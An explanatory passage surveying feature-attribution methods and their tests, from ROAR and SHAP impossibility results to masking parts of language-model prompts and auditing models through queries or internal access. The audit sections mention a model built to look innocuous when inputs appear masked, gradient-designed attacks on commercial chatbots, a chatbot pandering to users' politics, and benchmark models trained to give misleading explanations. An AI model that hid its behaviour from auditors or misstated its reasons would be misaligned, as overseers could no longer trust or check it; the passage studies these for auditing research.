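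This happens with real images too. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

One solution is to make the missing pixels hard to detect by filling each with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together.

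They then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

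The new test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), omits retraining because retraining no longer changed the rankings much. ROAD takes 33 seconds per method instead of more than an hour. It also tests the original model, which answers the objection that ROAR tests a retrained one. Counterfactual Training also avoids switching models if it comes before the scoring.

This is good evidence that more natural replacements make the tests more consistent, but consistent tests can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a bias toward blurred score maps. Blurring the maps before testing improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, even though the blur uses only the map itself and so can't add information about the model.

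The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks, and a block destroys more information than the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues showed this on bird photographs, using two kinds of random mask that did not depend on the model. With half of each image removed, retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle.

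This may explain part of the original ROAR result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. Their random ranking was also scattered, so any method that removes blocks could beat it easily. Blurring a noisy map could make it more useful to a reader who wants to know which region mattered, but a better ROAR result doesn't show that the map contains more information about the model.

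### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, skip the question of which pixels matter and ask whether scores can predict what the model will do if one feature changes a little. Their results cover methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of reference inputs. This is the efficiency axiom under another name.
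- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients.

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her rating. She looks at the scores and applies any rule she likes to choose between the two answers. The rule's specificity is the probability that she says "raise" when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she says "lower" when that is true. Both probabilities are for the worst case among the models that fit the description. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

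specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "lower" achieves 0 + 1. So no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the models include piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent, and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood.

With a single feature, the reason is easy to see. Let the applicant's income be 5, the reference income 0, and the neighbourhood everything from 4 to 6. Completeness then leaves no choice about the score, which must be f(5) − f(0). Each of these four models is a straight line between the points shown:

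| Model | f(0) | f(4) | f(5) | f(6) | Score | Effect of raising income from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No change |
| D | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but behave differently near the applicant, while A and D behave identically near her but have different scores. A high score therefore doesn't mean raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect.

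The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and any score, the function can be changed outside the neighbourhood until its average over the reference inputs produces that score. For a model with several features, adding up one such function per feature lets us set each score separately, by linearity. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have identical scores. If her rule returns "lower" with probability h given those scores, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h, so the two sum to at most 1.

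The trick works only if there is a gap between the neighbourhood and the reference. If the reference income were 4.9, each model's score would be a tenth of its slope near the applicant (0.2 for models A and D, −0.2 for B and 0 for C), so the score would always have the right sign. The usual references, such as a black image or the whole training set, are much further from the input, and choosing a smaller neighbourhood doesn't bring them closer. The model's gradient, which is its slope at the input, correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes but can fail for larger ones.

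The SHAP score of 10 is correct in all three models in the sense that it explains why the output is 10 higher than at the reference, but people often read more into scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. Model D shows why this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores.

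### How often this happens in trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network might never behave like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They prove that for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with random coefficients, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test inputs per data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They tried to predict both results from the scores.

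SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image results are weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely want to know how one pixel affects the output.

LIME partly succeeded in these experiments, even though it added independent random noise to the features. Such noise ignores the correlations between features, so the altered inputs weren't especially realistic. They were close to the original input, however, and closeness seems to matter more than realism for these questions.

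### Asking the model directly

Once the question is precise, the simplest method is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and she knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output moves by 1% somewhere in that range, it must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Each query that sets the feature to a random value in the range then has at least a 20% chance of detecting a change, and eleven such queries have at least a 91% chance. If the output doesn't depend on the feature, no query will give a false positive.

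Testing many features together takes more queries. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, again with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach won't replace attribution for someone who doesn't know which features to test. It suits the loan applicant well because she already knows which feature she wants to change.

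### Rankings that change with the random seed

The problems so far concern one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They deal with average importance over a whole data set, such as the mean size of a feature's SHAP values, and with collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated. They define three properties of a ranking:

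- Faithful to a model: feature j ranks above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher importance.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do with scores adding up here. The theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties when, for each pair of collinear features, some model gives j the higher importance and another gives it to k. The proof is a short contradiction:

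1. Since the ranking is complete, it puts one of the two features first. Call it j.
2. Since it is stable, j comes first for every model.
3. But some model gives k the higher importance, and a faithful ranking must put k first for that model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that feature rankings differ between models, which is plausible for features that play interchangeable roles. Swapping two such features in a model gives another equally accurate model, and a training procedure that treats the two features alike is equally likely to produce either model. Any fixed ranking of the two features is then wrong for half the models. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

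An analyst can train many models with different random seeds and average each feature's importance across them. As the number of models grows, the order of features that differ in importance stabilizes, while the average importances of interchangeable features become nearly equal. These averages are rarely exactly equal in practice, so the analyst treats two features as tied if the difference between them is small compared with how much that difference varies between models.

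In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, scores from two single models put a collinear pair of features in opposite orders 18.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two averages of 25 models. Recomputing one model's scores on resampled data didn't help, because the disagreement comes from training. For two closely related measurements of breast tumours, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and became stable only with 50.

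Averaging gives up the complete ranking, and the result no longer describes any particular model. Whether this matters depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter should welcome a tie between two genes that the data can't separate. But an auditor checking a company's model for discrimination needs to know what that model does, so Caraker and colleagues go too far in this case when they call a single-model audit a coin flip. If the moving company's model uses gender, the auditor should report it, even if another random seed would have produced a model that doesn't.

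### What realistic masking could fix

Realistic masking can help when a failure comes from the model's behaviour on strange inputs. It can stop black patches from adding evidence of a crossword puzzle, and it largely removes the differences between models that agree on natural data. The results with ROAD suggest it also improves tests of attribution scores.

Making masked inputs resemble natural data doesn't make a test less circular. If a method and a test fill in the missing pixels with the same generative model, they will still agree for reasons unrelated to the user's question. Researchers can avoid this by using cases with a known answer, such as Frye and colleagues' artificial outliers or the models with planted rules in the Pando benchmark.

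Realistic masking also can't make scores reliable for predicting the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof doesn't cover conditional replacement, although they expect similar results for it. But when the features are independent, conditional and marginal replacement are the same, so the theorem applies to both. In that case, every masked input can be realistic. Even if an income of 0 is ordinary, models A and B still get the same score. Realistic replacements come from other people in the data, who may be very different from the applicant.

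Even if every masked input is natural, attribution scores can mispredict a model's output when features interact. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, imagine a system that recommends 4 units of insulin and assigns scores of 1, 1 and 2 to three test results. A doctor might expect it to recommend 2 units for a patient with only the first two results, but it could recommend 3. They prove that for some models, any explanation simpler than the model must either change from one input to another or get some outputs wrong. Adding terms for combinations of features reduces the error, but better replacements for the masked features don't remove the interactions.

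Collinear features also remain a problem. In the earlier linear model, coefficients of 2 and 3 gave conditional scores of 2.45 and 2.55 at a correlation of 0.9. If a retrained model swaps the coefficients, the two features' scores swap under both marginal and conditional replacement. Conditional replacement makes the gap between the scores much smaller, but it produces a tie only when the two features are exact copies.

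Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem extends to conditional scores if the two features have equal effects on the outcome and the same place in the causal structure. If the effects differ enough, the order can be stable, but the paper gives conflicting estimates of how large the difference must be. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the order flips 48% of the time in one table and never in another. Their experiments used the SHAP package's interventional mode, which is a form of marginal replacement, so they provide little evidence about how stable conditional scores are in practice.

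## Masking parts of a language model's prompt

A lender's model has a fixed list of inputs, and its training table shows what natural inputs look like. A generative language model, the kind behind a chatbot, accepts any text and writes its response one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. BERT was trained on text with some words hidden, so its mask token at least appeared in its training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, point out that models trained only to predict the next token were not trained on masked text, so a prompt with gaps may be unlike anything in their training data.

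Unnatural prompts are also harder to identify. People send chatbots misspelled questions, half-finished sentences and computer code, so a prompt with one word missing may be ordinary. One with a fifth of its words missing probably isn't, but outsiders usually can't check because many developers don't disclose their training data.

The analyst also has to decide which output to measure, because a model can respond to the same prompt in countless ways. A common choice is to keep the original response and calculate its probability after the masked prompt. For a prompt p and a response with tokens r₁ to rₘ, this is a product of next-token probabilities:

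Pr(r | p) = Pr(r₁ | p) × Pr(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × Pr(rₘ | p, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

### What a missing word does to a sentence

Every way of masking a prompt disturbs something besides the information in the masked words.

| Method | Grammar | Position of later words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | Often broken | Shifts slightly | Can change completely, as when "not" disappears |
| Insert a placeholder | Broken by a foreign symbol | Stays the same if each token gets one placeholder | Unclear, unless the model has learned that the symbol means "missing" |
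| Swap in a plausible alternative | Usually intact | Stays the same if the new word has as many tokens | The new word adds information of its own |
| Remove a sentence or document | Mostly intact | Can shift a lot | Later sentences may refer to something that is gone |

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A model reads "The traffic light turned red, so the driver" and gives "stopped" a probability of 0.60 as the next word. If the analyst deletes "red", the probability is 0.40. She could instead average over the words that might plausibly fill the gap:

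| Word in the gap | Probability of this word | Probability of "stopped" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| green | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| amber | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.235 |

The score for "red" is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 with deletion and 0.60 − 0.235 = 0.365 with averaging. Deletion compares a red light with one that "turned", which this model treats more like a red light than a green one. Averaging compares it with a light of unknown colour. The average has to include "red" itself, since an unknown colour might be red. If the analyst tried only green and amber, the average would be 0.085/0.75 ≈ 0.11, and "red" would score 0.49. That score is also reasonable, but it measures the effect of changing the colour rather than hiding it.

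ReAgent, a 2024 method by Zhao and Shan, repeatedly replaces tokens with plausible alternatives and records how much the probability of the next token changes. The analyst has to choose how many tokens to replace at once and how many times to repeat the test, and both choices can affect the scores.

Swaps are easier to interpret when every prompt has the same form. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on billions of Visa payment records, written out as text, to sort them into two classes. They then changed the text of one field at a time, which amounts to marginal replacement in a prompt. Moving a payment to a higher price band raised the predicted probability of the positive class. The rates of positive cases in the training data would not have revealed this effect, because they were similar across the bands.

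However, Dou and colleagues warn that a swap can produce a record that doesn't resemble natural data, so they advise against reading the results as the effect of changing the payment itself.

### Removing whole sentences

Removing a whole sentence does less damage to grammar than removing a word, and a long document has far fewer sentences than words. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, takes advantage of both facts. It is for cases where a model answers from documents in its prompt and the user wants to know which sentences the answer came from:

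1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random subset of the sentences, and record the probability of the original response. Repeat this with many subsets.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the response from which sentences were present.
4. Penalise large coefficients, so that most of them become exactly zero. The coefficients that remain are the scores.

Let mᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and let y(m) be the log odds of the response. The fit chooses the scores wᵢ to minimize

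Σ [ y(m) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the sampled subsets and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to LIME with sentences as features. The penalty is the one that the Lasso uses, and it suits the task because most answers depend on only a few sentences. A sparse model of this kind needs far fewer samples than one in which every sentence might matter.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object that the method requires a lot of computation, works only at the level of sentences and handles redundancy poorly. For example, suppose two sentences both give the year of a space launch, and the language model answers correctly unless both are missing. The linear model, fitted to plain probabilities without the penalty, gives each sentence a score of 0.5. It also predicts a probability of 1.25 when both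 are present and 0.25 when neither is, although the true values are 1 and 0. These scores are still more useful than those from leave-one-out, which would give both sentences zero.

Pramanik and colleagues compared their method, HETA, with ContextCite and eight other methods on 2,000 paragraphs. HETA combines attention, the curvature of the model's output and the effect of masking each token. Each paragraph joins part of a story to a science text that contains the answer to a question, so a good method should give most of the credit to the science text. They rated each method by the total score of the important tokens in the science text minus the total for those in the story.

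On four models, HETA got between 4.25 and 5.10, and ContextCite got between −0.18 and −0.09. The test is sensible because the location of the useful evidence is known, but the figures are hard to interpret. The paper says the scores in each paragraph add up to 1, and HETA's scores can't be negative, so by this definition the difference can't exceed 1. The comparison is also a little unfair to ContextCite, which scores sentences rather than tokens.

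### Using the model to fill its own gaps

Conditional replacement usually requires a second model to estimate the masked features. But a language model already assigns probabilities to text, so it can fill the gaps in its own prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to remove the information in one token without deleting it. Their score for the prompt token pᵢ is

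Aᵢ = log [ Pr(r | p) / Pr(r | p with pᵢ unknown) ]

The token's position stays in the prompt, so later tokens don't move, but any token in the vocabulary could fill it. A positive score means that knowing the actual token makes the response more probable, while a negative score means that other tokens would, on average, have made it more probable.

The denominator takes some work, because a model that reads from left to right doesn't directly give the probability of a response to a prompt with a gap. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it as follows:

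1. Put each token t of the vocabulary in the gap and calculate the probability of the response, Pr(r | p with t).
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out how probable t is, given the rest of the prompt:

   w(t) = Pr(t | earlier tokens) × Pr(later tokens | earlier tokens, t) / Z

   where Z is the sum of the same product over the whole vocabulary.
3. Average the results of step 1 with these weights:

   Pr(r | p with pᵢ unknown) = Σₜ w(t) × Pr(r | p with t)

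In the traffic-light example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to the three colours after "The traffic light turned". The words ", so the driver" follow "red" with probability 0.010, "green" with probability 0.026 and "amber" with probability 0.004. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.040, gives the weights in the table: 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The score for "red" is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.235, or about 0.94.

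This improves on ordinary conditional replacement in one respect. Frye and colleagues had to assume an accurate model to show that v(S) is the correct probability of a label given the known features. Here the same model supplies the probabilities of both the prompt and the response, so the denominator is exactly the response's probability under the model's own distribution when the token is unknown, even if the model is inaccurate.

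The method still assumes that the model's probabilities for the words of a prompt are meaningful. This is doubtful for some chatbots, because developers often fine-tune them only on responses, and the resulting model may predict users' prompts poorly.

Scoring one token at a time also causes a familiar problem, which is that a token made obvious by the rest of the prompt scores close to zero even if the model relies on it. The token's weight is close to 1, so the numerator and denominator are nearly equal. This may explain why "Question", which the models treat as a single token, got a high score, while the two pieces of "Passage" got lower ones, since "age" is easy to guess once "Pass" is known. A reader could wrongly conclude from these scores that "Passage" mattered less to the model.

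Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. One prompt gave a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when the probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply that included the right year and a remark about declarative sentences. The "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred alternative was "entence". When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the reply began with a clear answer, and the nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well.

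They also replaced each prompt token with its most probable alternatives and generated new responses. When the token had a large positive or negative score, the responses varied more and the original response came back less often. This is encouraging, although the score measures nearly the same thing by definition.

The new scores were usually better than or about as good as those from five other methods, including LIME and ReAgent. But seven prompts are too few to say much about the method in general. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which may favour a score based on replacement.

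The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million combinations of prompt and response. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable tokens, which should change the scores little when the rest have tiny weights.

### Tests that reward damage

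Deletion tests also mask words, so a prediction may change because those words mattered or just because the model copes badly with broken text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unusual the altered text is to the model. They took 200 film reviews and altered the top-scoring 10% to 50% of tokens in each. They counted an altered review as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. They tested several kinds of alteration, including leaving the words in place but stopping the model from attending to them, and having a second language model, the editor, write fluent replacements.

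The table shows the share of altered reviews that counted as unnatural for Gemma-2b-instruct, a small model tuned to follow instructions. Each column covers one attribution method used to choose the tokens.

| How the tokens were altered | Size of the gradient | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Replaced with a mask symbol | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
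| Replaced with an unknown-word symbol | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Rewritten by one of three editors | 1.4–8.3% | 1.3–10.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

Placeholders did worst, and deletion did better than one might expect, at least when the tokens were selected by gradient or leave-one-out. The damage from deletion depends on which words are removed.

For the model fine-tuned on film reviews, almost none of the altered text counted as unnatural, whatever the method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate broken text better. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise such text, so the measure may work less well on these models.

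They then tested six kinds of attribution score. For each, they masked the top-scoring 10% of tokens and had the editor fill the gaps so that the review would get the opposite label. If the prediction didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. A better kind of score should need fewer changes to flip the prediction.

For the fine-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked much the same whether the test used editors, deletion or placeholders. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but deletion and placeholders gave quite different ones. This is good evidence that a test's replacement method can decide which attribution method appears best, but weaker evidence that the editors' ranking is right, because all three editors had the same kind of training and could share the same faults.

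An editor can also add evidence for the opposite label, for example by replacing "dull" with "brilliant". The test therefore measures how easily changing the chosen words can reverse the prediction, which isn't quite the same as how much the original words mattered.

By this measure, many of the scores performed poorly. With one of the editors, the fine-tuned model's prediction changed after an average of 33.5% of tokens were edited when they were chosen by gradient size, 44.1% when chosen by KernelSHAP, and 44.6% when chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the lowest average for any method was 40.8%, compared with 44.8% for random choices. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choices for that model.

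The results of a later comparison also depended on what replaced the masked tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by how much a small change to the numbers representing it would change the prediction. One version, Fisher Scope, uses the change most likely to alter the whole distribution over next tokens, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a particular answer. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in a story passage and had a model predict its last word. They used zeros first and then a padding token, which developers normally use to make texts equally long.

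The figures summarise the change in the log-probability of the correct word over 1,000 passages. A larger fall means the removed tokens mattered more.

| Model | Random tokens, zeros | Fisher Scope, zeros | Random tokens, padding | Fisher Scope, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.32 | −0.41 | −1.69 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.77 | −0.51 | −2.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.67 | −0.63 | −0.80 |
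| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.81 | −0.25 | −0.52 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their methods' advantage over older ones holds whichever replacement is used. That is fair for LLaMA and Qwen, where the lead over random tokens even grew. But on the smaller Gemma model, the lead shrank from 1.25 to 0.17, and all five attribution methods scored −0.80 or −0.81 with padding, too close to rank them meaningfully. On a translation task with the larger Gemma model, the best method changed from Integrated Gradients to one of the new ones when the replacement changed.

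### Scores for real mistakes

Most of these experiments use short texts with known answers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected mistakes that small Qwen models made on standard tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks with software tools. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, without any commas. The model broke the last instruction by putting a comma after its opening words, "In the land of thy golden halls".

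For each mistake, they found the first wrong token (here the comma) and a better alternative (here "and"). They then used AttnLRP, a method that works backwards through the network's layers, to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the prompt's tokens. Comparing two tokens cancels out whatever supports both equally. AttnLRP scores every prompt token in a single backward pass. The prompts for the software tasks averaged 12,374 tokens, so leave-one-out would have needed more than 12,000 runs for each mistake.

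In the travel plan, the smallest model gave the word "commas" no weight against adding a comma, while a larger Qwen model gave it some. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern among the mistakes that Tan and colleagues could explain.

To check the scores, they took 60 cases where the model had predicted the wrong token and masked the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with a related method and 3.7 with plain gradients. The first two methods succeeded in every case, and plain gradients in 96.7%.

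Changing an error by masking about two tokens is a striking result, but several things limit what we can conclude from it:

- The paper reports no comparison with random tokens. If masking two random words often changes the error too, the scores deserve less credit.
- It doesn't say what replaced the masked tokens, which could matter a great deal given the results for Gemma.
- Moving away from the wrong token isn't the same as choosing the right one.
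- The sample leaves out most mistakes. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each test met the conditions for analysis, usually because no single replacement token would have put the model back on course.

The prompt scores also showed no clear cause for 23 of 57 mistakes from three of the tests. Whether a cause is "clear" is partly a matter of opinion. Two people who independently labelled the programming mistakes agreed on only 47% of them at first, and on 88% of a later set after discussing the categories.

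Mathematics was the hardest. One model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. It correctly wrote "1.4" but then wrote 0 as the next digit. The error came from the calculation and not from any word in the prompt, so even perfect scores for the prompt couldn't explain it.

Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to find which parts of a prompt to rewrite. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" in the Cassini question is a small example. Such a rewrite is also a convenient way to check a score, because one can see whether the model's answer improves.

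### How much access each method needs

Anyone who can use a chatbot can delete words from a prompt and read the new response. The more precise methods need more than text:

| Method | What the analyst must be able to read |
|---|---|
| Deleting, swapping or removing sentences, for short answers | The text of the responses |
| ContextCite and ReAgent | The probability of a chosen response or token |
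| Probabilistic attribution (Shilpika and colleagues) | The probability of every token at every position, including the prompt |
| Jacobian Scopes, HETA and AttnLRP | The model's weights and gradients |

Token probabilities are outputs, so ContextCite, ReAgent and probabilistic attribution need only black-box access in principle. But many commercial services return only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Shilpika and colleagues note that the full probabilities are easy to get from a model running on the analyst's own computer.

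If only text is available, the analyst can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times. In the traffic-light example, 100 responses to each version of the prompt would estimate the 0.20 drop with a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to detect a large effect of one word, but not to rank dozens of words with similar effects. Probabilities are harder to estimate for long responses because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so the analyst has to decide which differences in wording count as a different answer.

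## What internal access adds to black-box testing

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP require only black-box access, so an auditor can use them to test a model she knows nothing about, even through a commercial interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, partly because queries are sure to show how a system would behave in practice. Masked queries give less assurance of this, because real users would never send most of them.

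Black-box testing can take many queries, because the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of features. It also can't distinguish two models that agree on every input the auditor tries. Suppose the moving company's model considers gender only for applicants from one small town, who make up one applicant in 10,000. If an auditor switches the gender of 1,000 random applicants, she has about a 10% chance of including anyone from the town, and she would need about 30,000 applicants for a 95% chance. If the model were a small decision tree and she could read it, she would find the rule in minutes. Finding it in a large neural network could be much harder, so the value of internal access depends on how well analysts can interpret the model.

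### The argument that audits need more than queries

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have full internal access to a model, including the ability to train it further. They also want auditors to see how the developer built and tested the system, including its training data and documentation.

One of the main arguments from Casper and colleagues is that a query can prove a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can prove there is no fault unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues' eleven-query test, for example, works only if the output never changes faster than the feature does. An auditor who understood the model's computation could sometimes rule out a fault for a whole class of inputs. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up this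 analysis is an unsolved problem, so auditors can't yet rely on it for large models.

They also think attribution by masking is often misleading and open to abuse. A developer could build a model that gives innocuous outputs whenever an input looks masked. The criminal-records classifier in the ManifoldShap experiment worked this way, and most of the attribution methods gave misleading results for it. An auditor with internal access could look for the part of the model that distinguishes natural inputs from masked ones.

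Other benefits of internal access are already practical. Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause a model to fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to design them on an open model, then trying them on the commercial models. Further training can also reveal harmful abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed.

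Casper and colleagues' example of a chatbot that panders to its users is less convincing. They suggest training a classifier to tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user has said he is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to his politics. But a capable language model almost certainly represents what the user has just said, so the classifier would succeed without showing whether the answers depend on the user's politics. The auditor could learn more by changing "conservative" to "liberal" in the prompt and comparing the answers, which takes only black-box access.

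Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They also say that internal access is necessary for a rigorous audit but doesn't guarantee one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later the same year, leaves open the question of when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Answering it requires an experiment where the right answer is known and every method gets the same queries.

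### Pando: 720 models with planted rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pando*, fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about descriptions with ten fields. The decisions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film and whether a request to an AI system violated the system's policy. Each copy learned its own random decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. A one-field tree might assign yes to every used car and no to every new one. Zhong and colleagues kept only the models that matched their trees on more than 95% of new examples.

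The models also differed in how they explained themselves, with 240 of each kind:

- No explanation: the model learned only to give decisions.
- Faithful: it learned to follow each decision with the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- Misleading: it learned to follow each correct decision with a reason from a different tree, which used none of the same fields.

The test had three steps:

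1. Run the model on ten random inputs and record its decisions.
2. Give these to GPT-5.1, along with the output of at most one tool applied to the same ten inputs, and have it write down the model's rule in words.
3. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to 90 other inputs, and count how often it matches the model's decisions.

For one of the tools, Zhong and colleagues prompted the model to explain a decision it had made. They started its answer with the decision and the word "because", and the model completed the sentence.

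Two other tools scored the input fields. The gradient method takes the difference Δ between the logits for "yes" and "no", and measures how quickly Δ changes with the numbers e that represent each token:

score of token t = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

Relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method by Jafari and colleagues, also works backwards from the output, but it changes how credit passes through some layers. A field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. For a used BMW and a model that output yes for every used car, RelP gave "condition" the highest score, 7.85. Price came second with 6.82, although it was irrelevant, and colour came last with 0.91.

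The remaining tools describe the model's internal state. The logit lens shows which words the model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. Sparse autoencoders list the active internal patterns, with a short description of each. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such patterns affect one another and the output.

The table shows the percentage of decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side.

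| Information added to the ten queries | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models for explanations of their own behavior worked best when those explanations were faithful. Otherwise, RelP worked best, but it beat queries alone by only about four or five points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve the predictions, and circuit tracing made them slightly worse in two of the three columns.

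RelP was much better at identifying which fields mattered than at predicting decisions. For models without explanations, it scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure of whether a stated rule includes the right fields and leaves out the wrong ones, against 61.6 for queries alone. But predicting every decision also requires knowing the threshold for each test, and ten examples can't determine the thresholds for all 15 tests in a four-field tree. On those trees, RelP's accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 59.0% for copying the decision on the most similar of the ten examples.

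Internal access helped most when few queries were available. With three queries instead of ten, RelP's lead over queries alone grew to about ten points for models with no explanation or a misleading one. The gap between the methods narrowed as the number of queries rose towards 50. An auditor who can easily send thousands of queries may therefore gain less from gradients than in these tests.

### A limit on what internal evidence can add

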